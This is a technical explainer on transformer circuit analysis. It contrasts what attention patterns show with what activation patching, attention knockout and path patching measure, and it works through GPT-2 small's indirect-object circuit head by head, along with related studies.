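# Attention patterns and causal patching in transformer circuit analysis

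## What an attention pattern shows and what a patch measures

Circuit analysis tries to explain the behavior of transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, by finding the internal components responsible. Much of this work starts with attention heads, the many small units that move information between the words of a text. Each head produces an attention pattern, a table giving the share of attention that every position gives to itself and to each earlier position. The table is easy to plot and often easy to read. For example, a bright square joining "she" to "Mary" suggests that the head is finding whom the pronoun refers to. Activation patching is slower. The analyst replaces one internal value with its value from a run on a different text and measures how much the output changes. This makes patching an experiment rather than an observation, and its results do not always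 agree with what the attention pattern suggests.

The doubt about attention goes back to an exchange in 2019. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied recurrent networks, an older design that processes text word by word, with an added attention layer. The attention weights correlated only weakly with other measures of a word's importance, and very different weights often gave almost the same prediction. For one negative film review, the trained weights fell on "waste"; Jain and Wallace constructed weights that fell on "was" and got the same score. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that this test changed the weights independently of the model that had learned to compute them, and that an explanation need not be the only possible one. They also found that some of the datasets hardly needed attention: on one news task, forcing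 equal weights on all words lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, only from 0.964 to 0.960. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, took a middle position, concluding that attention predicts importance noisily and is no "fail-safe indicator". These papers did not settle what attention weights mean in a transformer with a hundred or more heads stacked in layers. Researchers turned increasingly to removing heads or replacing their outputs, a shift that Kadem and Zheng (2026) trace in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*.

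### The parts of a transformer

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. The model keeps a vector, or list of numbers, at each token's position. In GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model that is the main example here, each vector has 768 numbers. The vector initially encodes the token and its position, and each layer adds to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel, because a layer affects later layers only through what it adds to the stream. Attention layers move information between positions. The MLP layers between them are small feed-forward networks that work on each position separately. GPT-2 small has 12 attention layers with 12 heads each, for a total of 144 heads.

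After the last layer, the model compares the vector at the final position with an unembedding vector for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary. Each comparison gives a score called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

Inside a head, the position that receives information is the destination, $i$, and a position it reads from is a source, $j$. In a model of this type a source can be the destination itself or any earlier position, never a later one. The head multiplies the residual-stream vectors $x$ by three learned matrices. The destination supplies a query, $q_i = W_Q x_i$. Every source supplies a key, $k_j = W_K x_j$, and a value, $v_j = W_V x_j$. The match between query and key, passed through a softmax, sets the attention weight:

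$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{n \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_n / \sqrt{d})}$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The head then averages the values using these weights and multiplies the result by an output matrix $W_O$. Since all of that is linear, $W_O$ and $W_V$ combine into one matrix, $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, and the head's output at the destination is

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\,(W_{OV}\, x_j)$$

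(The formula omits constant bias terms, and $x_j$ stands for the vector as the head receives it, after a rescaling step called layer normalisation.)

Queries and keys enter only through $A_{ij}$, while values and the output matrix enter only through $W_{OV}x_j$. Elhage and colleagues therefore distinguish a QK circuit, which determines where the head attends, from an OV circuit, which determines what it writes from whatever it attends to. To show that the split is real, they suggest a thought experiment in which the model is run once to record every attention pattern, then run again with those patterns held fixed. In a transformer without MLP layers, and leaving layer normalisation aside, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens, with the patterns acting as coefficients.

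Two properties of $A_{ij}$ limit what we can infer from it. The weights for one destination must sum to one, so a large weight may only mean that the other sources scored lower. Even when no source is useful to a head, its attention must go somewhere, often to the first token. Also, $x_j$ is the vector at a position, and by the middle layers it includes information that earlier heads moved there from other positions, so attention to the position of "John" may have little to do with the name.

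"Circuit" also has a wider sense. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) treat the model as a graph, with components such as heads as nodes and the interactions between them as edges. A circuit is a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. An attention pattern suggests where an edge might run, but does not show whether the edge carries anything that matters to the behaviour.

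### Length and direction

The output formula multiplies each attention weight by a vector, and these vectors differ in length and direction. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured the lengths in BERT, an early transformer that fills in missing words. In the average head, the standard deviation of the length was 22% of its mean, and in one head the lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. Two tokens with equal attention in that head could add vectors to its output that differ thirteenfold in length.

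Direction matters because the vectors are summed and can cancel. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, put the pieces together by asking how much of a head's output, measured along the output's own direction, comes from source $j$:

$$c_{ij} = A_{ij} \times \frac{\lVert W_{OV}x_j \rVert}{\lVert o_i \rVert} \times \cos(o_i,\, W_{OV}x_j)$$

The three factors are the attention weight, the relative length of the written vector and its alignment with the total. These contributions sum to one, as attention weights do, but a token whose vector points against the total gets a negative number. To test whether the extra factors matter, Cunningham and Muça Cirone used a version of the measure that compares each head's writes with the output of the whole layer. They ranked tokens by it and by simpler measures in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, set the value vectors of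 the top or bottom tokens to zero in every layer, and recorded how much worse the models predicted the text. Raw attention weights were the worst at identifying important tokens. Adding length improved the ranking, and adding direction improved it further. The main comparison left out tokens that behave like the first one, so the tendency of heads to attend to those tokens by default is not the only reason raw attention did worst.

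Alignment with a layer's output is still a general measure, but a circuit analyst usually wants to know whether a token pushed the model toward one particular answer. Measuring that requires a task with a right answer and a wrong one.

### The indirect-object task

The task that Wang and colleagues chose has become a standard test case. The model sees

> When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to

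and should continue with "Mary". The first clause introduces two people and the second repeats one of them as the giver, so the receiver, the indirect object, has to be the other. A simple procedure solves it: list the names, strike out any that occurs twice, and output what remains. Wang and colleagues generated sentences of this kind from 15 templates, with random names, places and objects.

"Interpretability in the Wild" scored GPT-2 small mainly by the logit difference, the logit of the right name (such as "Mary") minus the logit of the repeated one ("John"). Across 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. Because softmax exponentiates the logits, a difference of 3.56 means odds of about 35 to 1 for "Mary" over "John". The average probability of the right name was only 49%, since other continuations, such as "the", also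 receive some probability. One advantage of the logit difference is that anything that raises both names' logits equally cancels out. For instance, a component that detects that a name should come next doesn't affect the score unless it also favors one of the two names.

### What one source token adds to the answer

The logit difference splits up neatly. Write $u_{\text{Mary}}$ and $u_{\text{John}}$ for the two unembedding vectors, and leave the final layer normalisation aside for a moment. Each logit is the dot product of an unembedding vector with the last residual-stream vector, so

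$$\text{logit difference} = (u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}}) \cdot x_{\text{final}}$$

The vector $x_{\text{final}}$ is a sum of the token's starting vector, every head's output at that position and every MLP's output. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out this decomposition: each component makes its own additive contribution to the logits. For one head the contribution to the difference is $(u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}}) \cdot o_i$. The head's output is itself a sum over source tokens, which gives the contribution of a single source:

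$$\text{contribution of } j = A_{ij} \times \big[(u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}}) \cdot (W_{OV}\,x_j)\big]$$

The bracket is the dot product of what the head writes from token $j$ and the direction that separates the two answers. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) uses the same split for factual recall and calls it "DLA by source token", where DLA stands for direct logit attribution. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) sums the terms over whole spans of a prompt to compare the influence of two parts of the input.

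Attention alone would be enough if the bracket in the formula had the same value for every source, because contributions would then be proportional to attention weights. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) proves a similar result for its own score, which reduces to an attention-based one when the OV output does not vary with position. The condition fails badly in the indirect-object task, where a head that copies names writes toward "Mary" from one source and toward "John" from another, which are opposite directions on the Mary-minus-John axis.

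An invented example shows the size of the problem. Suppose a head at the final position of the sentence above has the following weights and projections, with the two occurrences of "John" counted together:

| Source token | Attention weight | Projection | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "When" (first token) | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| "Mary" | 0.08 | 12 | 0.96 |
| "John" | 0.02 | −12 | −0.24 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.765 |

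The first token takes 90% of the attention but supplies about 6% of the head's net effect on the answer. On a plot, the head would seem to do almost nothing except attend to "When". The pattern does give the right order and ratio, four to one, for the sizes of the two names' contributions, because their projections are equal in size. It is misleading when comparing a name with a token from which the head writes almost nothing. It also doesn't show the sign of the effect. Reversing the sign of $W_{OV}$ would leave the pattern unchanged but make the head push toward "John". GPT-2 small has heads that attend to the right name and lower its logit.

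### What the formula leaves out

The contribution formula covers only the direct effect, the part that reaches the output without passing through later components. It omits the effect a head has when a later head uses its output as part of a query or a key, which may be large. The model computes the next-token logits from the final position alone, so a head that writes only at an earlier position, such as the second "John", has a direct contribution of exactly zero.

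In the final layer normalisation, before unembedding, the model divides the residual-stream vector by its standard deviation, $\sigma$. The other parts of the operation are fixed and can go into the unembedding matrix, but $\sigma$ depends on everything in the vector, so removing one head changes the scale of all the others' contributions. The usual shortcut is to hold $\sigma$ at the value it had in the run. This divides every source's contribution by the same number, so the shares in the table stay the same and only the absolute sizes change.

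The shortcut's accuracy depends on how it is used. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, compared it with the true direct effect, which they found by subtracting a head's output from the last residual-stream vector and normalising again. Across the heads of GPT-2 small, on 1,000 passages of ordinary text, the shortcut was off by 49% of the average effect. The error was zero in a version of the model they had fine-tuned to run without layer normalisation, which shows that the error comes from $\sigma$. They measured the logit of the correct next token, not a difference between two logits. The error grows with the size of the quantity that $\sigma$ divides, so it is probably smaller for a difference of a few units than for a raw logit. Wang and colleagues, who ignored the final normalisation when they projected head outputs onto the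 names, report that approximate corrections gave similar results.

### What a patch measures

Activation patching avoids both gaps by letting the model do the arithmetic. An activation is any intermediate value in a run, such as the output of one head at one position. The basic procedure, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, lay it out, needs two prompts that differ in some chosen respect:

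1. Run the model on one prompt and save its activations. This is the counterfactual run.
2. Run the model on the other prompt, the original, but at one chosen point replace the activation with the saved one.
3. Let every later layer compute as usual from the altered value, and read off the logit difference.
4. Compare it with the logit difference of the original run without the replacement.

Analysts often rescale the result so that it does not depend on how far apart the prompts were to begin with. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, divide the change that the patch causes by the whole gap between the two unpatched runs:

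$$\text{patching effect} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{original}}}{LD_{\text{counterfactual}} - LD_{\text{original}}}$$

where $LD$ is the logit difference, with the same two names in the same order throughout. Zero means that the replacement changed nothing, and one means that this single activation carried the output all the way to its counterfactual value. Several variants of the procedure exist, and they can give different answers about the same head.

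Patching traces a difference between prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda compare "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these finds the components that process which leader is named. It misses the components that register that the answer should be a country, because their activations are much the same in both runs. The choice of the second prompt therefore determines what the experiment can detect.

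For the indirect-object task, Wang and colleagues kept the template but used three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". No name repeats, and neither "Mary" nor "John" appears. We can replace the invented head's output with its output on this second prompt. We assume that the new names project to zero on the Mary-minus-John direction, as we would roughly expect on average over random names, and that the first token keeps its attention weight of 0.90. The contributions from "Mary" and "John" then disappear, and the head's direct contribution falls from 0.765 to 0.045, a loss of 0.72. The result doesn't depend on how the remaining tenth of the attention is split among Alice, Bob and Charlie, because none of them contributes along this direction.

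The patch doesn't change the first token's contribution of 0.045. "When" comes before any name, and a position in GPT-2 can draw only on itself and earlier ones, so its vector is identical in both runs. If its attention weight is also the same, so is its contribution. The head's pattern might even look identical in the two runs, with 0.90 on the first token and the rest on the names, even though the patch removes nearly all of the head's effect on the choice between Mary and John. The remaining 0.045 still favors "Mary" slightly, but no patch between these two prompts could reveal it.

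In a real model, the logit difference may not fall by exactly 0.72. Later heads and MLPs compute their outputs from the altered vector, and the final normalisation rescales the result, so the patch measures the head's total effect through every route. The drop will be larger if a later head amplifies the "Mary" signal and smaller if a later head compensates for its loss. The patch also gives only one number for the whole head, which doesn't show which source token the effect came from.

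## Choosing a patch that tests the attention reading

Analysts usually draw a more specific claim from an attention pattern than patching the head's whole output can test. Suppose a head attends from the final position to "Mary", and an analyst concludes that it copies the name into the answer. But the head may have no effect on the answer, its effect may come from another token, or it may read information at the "Mary" position that is unrelated to the name. Different interventions test these possibilities. In the table, an edge is a single entry of the attention pattern, linking one destination to one source.

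| Replaced or removed | Kept from the original run | What a large effect means |
|---|---|---|
| The head's output | Everything before the head | The head affects the answer |
| Its values | Its attention pattern | The content it reads matters |
| Its attention pattern | Its values | Where it attends matters |
| One attention edge | Its other scores and all its values | The answer depends on that route |
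| Its queries or its keys | The other of the two, and its values | The replaced side steers the head |

### Pattern and values

Leave the output matrix aside and write $Av$ for a head's weighted sum of values, $\sum_j A_j v_j$, in the original run. In the counterfactual run the weights are $A + \Delta A$ and the values are $v + \Delta v$. Multiplying out and subtracting the original gives the change:

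$$\Delta(Av) = (A + \Delta A)(v + \Delta v) - Av = (\Delta A)\,v + A\,(\Delta v) + (\Delta A)(\Delta v)$$

Patching only the pattern produces the term $(\Delta A)v$, and patching only the values produces $A(\Delta v)$. Neither patch includes the interaction term $(\Delta A)(\Delta v)$. A value patch leaves the pattern unchanged because the head computes its pattern from queries and keys alone.

An invented head shows how the terms behave. At the final position it attends to the two names in the opening clause, with weight 0.8 on the name that occurs only once in the sentence and 0.2 on the other. From "Mary" it writes +5 along the Mary-minus-John direction, and from "John" −5. On "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it adds 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5 = 3 to the logit difference. The same two names allow three other arrangements. The last three columns show how much each patch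 into the original run changes the head's contribution:

| Counterfactual prompt | Weights on the two name positions | Contribution | Output patch | Pattern patch | Value patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John and Mary … Mary | 0.8, 0.2 | −3 | −6 | 0 | −6 |
| Mary and John … Mary | 0.2, 0.8 | −3 | −6 | −6 | 0 |
| John and Mary … John | 0.2, 0.8 | 3 | 0 | −6 | −6 |

With "John and Mary … Mary", the head's contribution goes from 3 to −3, although its attention pattern is identical in the two runs. The head attends to the same position, which now holds a different name, so the whole change is in the values and comparing the two attention plots would not reveal it. With "John and Mary … John", the output patch has no effect, because the head's attention follows "Mary" to the second position and the head writes the same output as before. The pattern and value patches each have an effect of −6,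 and the interaction of +12 cancels them. An output patch can therefore show no effect even when the head does exactly what the analyst suspects.

The demonstration notebook for TransformerLens, a software library for inspecting language models, runs both partial patches on every head of GPT-2 small. It uses eight indirect-object prompts and changes only the name in the second clause, as in "Mary and John … Mary". A head's value and pattern effects added up to roughly its output effect, so the interaction was small in this test. Some heads mattered almost entirely through their values and others almost entirely through their patterns. The heads that copy names into the answer showed no value effect because the paired prompts are the same up to the second clause, which makes the values at the first two names identical in both runs. The result therefore doesn't show whether the content these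 heads read matters. Testing that requires a counterfactual with different names in those positions.

An analyst can also write an attention pattern by hand instead of copying one from another run. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) did this with GPT-2 medium in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*. Their prompts described three colored objects and asked for the color of one. The model always named one of the three colors but picked the right one only 49.6% of the time. The researchers chose four heads that, on the indirect-object task, make the model less likely to output whatever they attend to. They forced these heads to split their attention from the final position between the two wrong colors. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes. Where these heads attend can clearly decide the answer. The experiment is weaker evidence about what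 the heads do without intervention, since their own patterns gave the model little help on this task.

### Cutting one edge

A pattern patch changes a whole row of weights at once. To test a single route, analysts use attention knockout, which sets the score between one destination and one source to minus infinity before the softmax. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so the source gets no weight. The softmax then divides by a smaller total, and every other weight in the row grows by a factor of $1/(1 - A_j)$. If the head's output is $o$ and it writes the vector $w_j$ from the blocked source, the new output is

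$$o' = \frac{o - A_j w_j}{1 - A_j}$$

A knockout therefore removes one contribution and scales up all the others. The scaling hardly matters when $A_j$ is small, but it can dominate when $A_j$ is large. The head in the earlier example gives 0.90 of its attention to "When" and adds 0.765 to the logit difference. Knocking out the edge to "When" raises the weights on "Mary" and "John" from 0.08 and 0.02 to 0.80 and 0.20. Their projections stay at 12 and −12, so the head's contribution rises to 7.2, more than nine times the original, even though the edge itself contributed only 0.045. Setting the weight to zero after the softmax, without rescaling, gives 0.72 instead, which is the original contribution minus the edge's 0.045. However, the row then sums to 0.10, which never happens in a normal run. After a minus-infinity knockout, it is worth checking where the freed attention went.

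Khan, Akhil P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, applied knockout to Laya, a 421-million-parameter model that answers multiple-choice questions. Each option has a name and a description, and the model computes the option's score at a marker token in front of them. When Khan and colleagues moved the names onto the wrong descriptions, their fine-tuned version of Laya followed the name on 66.9% of 320 questions. Blocking attention from each marker to its own option's name, in only 4 of the 28 layers, reduced that to 16.2%. Blocking attention from the markers to the question in the same layers made almost no difference. Yet the question received an average of 27.4% of the markers' attention in the middle layers, while the names received 12.3% even in the layers where they got the most.

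On ordinary questions, with every name in its proper place, accuracy was 90.3%. It was still 90.0% when Khan and colleagues blocked the names in those four layers and 88.4% when they blocked the descriptions, because the model could find the answer from either one. Testing knockouts only on these questions would have missed both routes. Accuracy also stayed at 90.3% when they blocked all attention from the markers to the text that the questions were about, in all 28 layers. The model presumably needs that text to answer, so its content must have reached the scores some other way, perhaps through the options' own tokens. A knockout shows whether the answer depends on a particular route, but the answer can still depend on information that arrives by another route.

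Khan and colleagues also compared attention with causal effects directly. Across 13 windows of four layers, the attention from markers to names had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the drop from blocking those edges, though the windows overlap, so there are fewer than 13 independent points. Across all 448 heads, the correlation between a head's attention to names and the effect of ablating the head was 0.01. The gap may be partly due to a difference between the tests. Blocking an edge removes exactly what the attention weight describes, while ablating a head also removes everything the head reads from other tokens. The results therefore don't establish that attention is a good guide to layers but useless for heads.

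### Queries, keys and paths

If a head's pattern matters, patching its queries and keys separately can help show what produces it. Replacing the query at a destination can change every score in that row, while replacing the key at one source changes only that source's score, though the softmax also shifts the other weights. Neither patch changes the values, so any effect comes through the pattern. Because queries and keys are multiplied together, as are patterns and values, the effects of separate patches may not add up to the effect of changing both.

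A query patch can show that something at the destination steers the head. It doesn't show which earlier component put it there. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to trace such links. The sender is the head whose output changes. The receivers are the places where the change may arrive, such as the queries of a later head or the final state of the residual stream. The procedure takes four runs:

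1. Run the model on the counterfactual prompt and save every activation.
2. Run it on the original prompt and save every activation.
3. Run the original prompt again with the sender's output replaced by its counterfactual value. Hold all other heads' outputs at their values from step 2, but let the MLPs and layer normalisation recompute. Record the values that the receivers would take in this run.
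4. Run the original prompt a last time, setting only the receivers to the recorded values. Let everything after them compute as usual, and compare the logit difference with the one from step 2.

Holding the other heads fixed in step 3 blocks every route from sender to receiver that passes through another head. It also confines the change to one position, because only attention moves information between positions. A head that writes at the second "John" can alter a later head's key or value at that position, but not a query at the end of the sentence. In step 4 the other heads are no longer held fixed, so the altered receiver has its full effect on the output.

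The MLPs recompute in step 3, so the "direct" effect that Wang and colleagues report includes routes through MLPs. The contribution formula for a source token leaves these routes out. They averaged each path's effect over more than 200 pairs of prompts and worked backward from the logits, finding first the heads that affect them and then the heads that affect those heads' queries, keys or values. For some experiments on whole groups of heads, they used ordinary patching instead, because later heads in a group respond to earlier ones and path patching would have suppressed that response.

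Path patching can distinguish structures that ordinary patching cannot. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two components, A and B, that both affect the output. A may act only through B, or it may act on the output directly while B reads from A and boosts or dampens the same signal. The results of patching A or B look the same in both cases, but patching the direct path from A to the output has an effect only in the second.

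### Which way to patch

The basic patching procedure, which Heimersheim and Nanda call noising, copies an activation from the altered prompt into the normal one to test whether that activation is necessary for the behavior. The reverse, which they call denoising, copies an activation from the normal prompt into the altered one to test whether it is sufficient to restore the behavior. Wang and colleagues used noising in their path-patching experiments, while the TransformerLens notebook uses denoising.

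Noising and denoising can give different results. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in a later layer raises the logit of "Prize" when both words are present. The altered prompt has two random words instead. Noising shows that the head, the neuron and both words are necessary. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because restoring the head's output still leaves "Peace" missing. When two heads do the same job and either is enough, denoising identifies both, but noising either one has no effect because the other still works. Self-repair can hide a head from noising in a similar way.

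This matters for attention because one head often steers where a second head attends, and the second head copies the token it finds there. Both heads are needed, so restoring the steering signal doesn't help if the altered prompt no longer contains the token to copy.

### The counterfactual prompt

Zhang and Nanda showed in 2023 how much the choice of altered prompt can change the result. They denoised the heads of GPT-2 small one at a time on the indirect-object task and counted a head as detected if its effect lay more than two standard deviations from the average. When they altered only the second "John", no combination of method and metric detected more than one of the three heads that Wang and colleagues had found copying the right name. When they replaced the two names in the first clause with random ones and left the second "John" alone, they detected all three using the logit difference,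 along with both heads that make the right name less likely. They detected none of the heads that steer the copying heads' attention, probably because "Mary" was no longer there to attend to.

Both prompts are valid, but an analyst who used only one of them would draw a different circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small prompt changes when searching for components, because these narrow down what each component tracks. To confirm a finished circuit, they recommend prompts that vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle, such as all the names at once.

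Some earlier studies skipped the second prompt and added random noise to the embeddings of the important tokens. Zhang and Nanda compared this with swapping in a similar token. In a test of factual recall in GPT-2 XL, noise produced a peak in the effects of the MLP layers two to five times as high as swapping did. On addition and subtraction in GPT-J, swapping produced the sharper peak, by up to a factor of four, so there is no simple correction for the difference between the two methods.

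The attention patterns suggest one reason for it. On normal indirect-object prompts, the name-copying heads gave 0.58 of their attention to the correct name. After a swap of the second "John", they attended just as selectively to the new correct name. With noise instead of a swap, they split their attention between the names, 0.26 to one and 0.21 to the other. The noise seems to have put the model in a state where these heads no longer worked normally. Zhang and Nanda called their evidence tentative but recommended swapping tokens wherever possible.

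### What replaces an ablated head

Ablation raises the same problem because something has to replace the removed output. Zero is the simplest choice, but it isn't neutral, since later components may rely on the head's average output as a constant. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results and used mean ablation instead. A mean keeps whatever is constant across the prompts averaged. One name always repeats in indirect-object prompts, so averaging over them would keep the signal that a name repeats. So Wang and colleagues averaged over prompts with three different names, separately for each template to keep the grammar the same.

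Resample ablation takes the value from another single input, which makes it the same operation as noising. The replacement is a value that the model really produces, which an average may not be. But it also brings information from the other input with it. The head with 0.90 of its attention on "When" shows the consequences, counting direct contributions only:

- Zero ablation lowers the logit difference by 0.765.
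- Output from the prompt with three new names lowers it by 0.72.
- Output from the same prompt with every "Mary" and "John" exchanged lowers it by 1.44, because the head now favors "John".

If the model's logit difference is 3.56 on the original prompt, zero with three new names and −3.56 with the names exchanged, the last two patches both have a rescaled effect of about 0.20. The score needs careful interpretation in the exchanged case, because a patch that only removes any preference between the names brings the logit difference to zero, halfway between the two runs, and so scores 0.5.

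### The metric

Probability can't fall below zero, so measuring it can miss heads that work against the right answer. In one of Zhang and Nanda's tests, the altered prompt had three random names, and the model gave the original right name a probability of only 0.0005. Restoring a head that pushes against this name should make it less likely, but its probability had almost no room to fall. Both heads of this kind showed up in the logit difference, which has no lower limit, but not in the probability.

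The metric also affected which tokens seemed important. In factual recall with swapped tokens, Zhang and Nanda summed the effects of patching MLP layers at each part of the subject's name. The total at the last token was 4.33 times the total at the middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times by logit difference. They generally recommend logit difference, although its value depends on which wrong answer is chosen. They consider KL divergence, which compares the whole output distributions, a reasonable alternative for finding circuits.

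Changes in accuracy can also be hard to interpret, because a small shift in scores can flip many nearly tied answers. Khan and colleagues checked for this in Laya. Before the knockout, the option with the right name led the option with the right description by a median of 12.2 logits. Afterward it trailed by 22.4, so the result did not come from a few nearly tied answers.

### Controls

Even a well-designed patch can succeed for the wrong reason. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, studied models that see examples of three-token sequences and must complete a new one. The last token repeats the first under the ABA rule and the second under the ABB rule. Earlier research had found three groups of heads for this task. The first group turns tokens into abstract variables, the second applies the rule to those variables, and the third retrieves the token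 that the rule selects. Wessel copied these heads' outputs from a prompt with ten examples, called the donor, into a prompt with one example. In Gemma 2-2B, a small Google model, this raised accuracy on ABA from 16.5% to 87.5%.

The donor's last example was the same as the target's only example, so the patch might have carried information about particular tokens rather than the rule. To test this, Wessel used shuffled-token donors, which follow the same rule and have the same number of examples but share no tokens with the target. Any improvement with these donors must come from something more abstract than the tokens. Patching only the rule-applying heads in Gemma raised accuracy to 70.5% with the matched donor and to 54.0% with the shuffled one, so about 69% of the improvement remained. In Llama 3.1-8B, both donors raised accuracy from 59.5% to 83.0%.

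Copying many activations from a ten-example prompt might also help regardless of which heads they come from. To test this, Wessel patched the same number of randomly chosen heads from outside the circuit, at the same positions. Gemma's accuracy fell to 9.0%. Llama's rose by 7 points. This could be chance with 200 prompts, or it could mean that part of the improvement in Llama was not specific to the circuit.

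Wessel requires the matched donor to beat both controls before crediting the circuit. Llama's tie at 83.0% fails that criterion, yet Wessel takes it as evidence that the rule-applying heads carry the rule independently of the tokens. This interpretation is reasonable because a shuffled donor still contains the rule, but it makes the shuffled donor a test of what the patch carries, so a good score from it doesn't indicate failure. A donor with a different rule is a better check on whether the rule transfers. Wessel ran this check on prompts with no examples. The continuation of the same two-token query tended to be its first token after a patch from an ABA donor and its second after a patch from an ABB donor.

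Random heads make a stricter control when they come from the same layers as the heads under test. Otherwise, patching them may have no effect simply because they sit too early or too late in the model. Merullo and colleagues used this control in the colored-objects task. When they blocked attention to the question in the heads that seemed to gather its content, accuracy fell from 49.6% to 35%, close to the one-in-three rate of guessing among the colors. When they blocked it in three random heads from the same layers, accuracy was 49.9%. For a single edge, the matching control is another edge in the same layers that carries at least as much attention, as the markers' edges to the question did in Laya.

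Khan and colleagues took two steps to avoid fitting an explanation to their results. They chose which layers and heads to examine using two sets of answer options, then tested the choice on two other sets. On those, the knockout cut name-following from 75.0% to 19.4%. They also wrote down their predictions before running the experiments. Of the 12 they could score, 9 failed, including the prediction that the model would read the names in the first third of its layers.

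## The indirect-object circuit, head by head

Wang and colleagues traced the circuit backward from the logits, using path patching to find heads and only then looking at where those heads attend. We can therefore compare the two kinds of evidence at each step and ask whether the attention pattern alone would have led to the same conclusion.

The circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting both from zero. The positions refer to the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The "S" in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, the repeated name.

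| Class | Heads | Writes at | Attends mainly to | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" | "Mary" | Raise the logit of the name they attend to |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | "to" | "Mary" | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | Eight heads in layers 9 to 11 | "to" | The names, in varying ways | Replace ablated name movers |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" | Second "John" | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
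| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Second "John" | First "John" | Signal the repeat and its position |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Second "John" | "went" | Send the same signal by another route |
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | First "John" | Let the induction heads find "went" |

### The heads that write the answer

The first experiment patched the direct path from each head at the final position to the logits. Only a few heads, all in the last layers, had a large effect. Patching head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 lowered the logit difference sharply, while patching 10.7 or 11.10 raised it.

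The first three heads gave "Mary" an average of 0.59 of their attention. Wang and colleagues suspected that these heads copy whatever name they attend to, and ran two tests. The first compared each head's attention to a name with the dot product of the head's output and that name's unembedding vector. Over 500 samples, the correlation was above 0.81. The contribution formula partly explains this, since a head's write from a token is its attention weight times a projection. Any head with a fairly steady, positive projection for names would show a high correlation.

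The second test, which doesn't use attention, multiplies the residual-stream vector at a name's position after the first MLP layer by the head's OV matrix and converts the result to logits. The copy score is the share of cases in which that name has one of the five highest logits. All three heads scored above 95%, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The test is approximate because the input to a head in layer 9 or 10 includes contributions from many more layers. Still, it is direct evidence about the OV circuit, which attention patterns can't provide.

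Heads 10.7 and 11.10 attend in the same way as the name movers but write in the opposite direction. When Wang and colleagues reversed the sign of these heads' OV matrices, the copy score was 98%, against 12% for an average head. Each head substantially lowers the circuit's logit difference, from 4.07 with both removed to 3.13 with only 10.7 restored and 3.27 with only 11.10 restored.

An analyst with only the attention plots would have put all five heads in one class and gotten the sign of the effect wrong for two of them. Path patching revealed the mistake, but anyone who checked the OV matrices as well as the attention plots would have found the correct signs from the copy score, which needs no patching.

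The reason a model would have heads that lower the right answer's logit is less clear. Wang and colleagues speculated that these heads hedge the prediction, since confident mistakes greatly increase the training loss. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) found that such opposition is common in the circuit. Seven of the ten later heads that their intervention could reach were already acting as counterweights before any ablation.

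### The heads that steer the name movers

The name movers attend more to "Mary" than to "John", and something earlier in the model must cause that difference. An earlier head can influence a name mover through its queries, keys or values. Wang and colleagues focused on the queries at the final position. They set aside the values because the name movers seem simply to copy the tokens they attend to, and the keys at "Mary" because the name comes so early in the sentence that its vector can't encode which name will repeat.

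Path patching to these queries identified heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. When the researchers patched all four at once, the name movers attended less to "Mary" and more to the first "John". These heads therefore affect the answer by changing where the name movers attend.

The patch shows that the output of these heads works against "John" as the answer. Their attention patterns alone could suggest that they copy "John" to the end of the sentence as a possible answer, because on average they give 0.51 of their attention to the second "John". Much of the information they carry is the location of the first "John", a token to which they don't directly attend.

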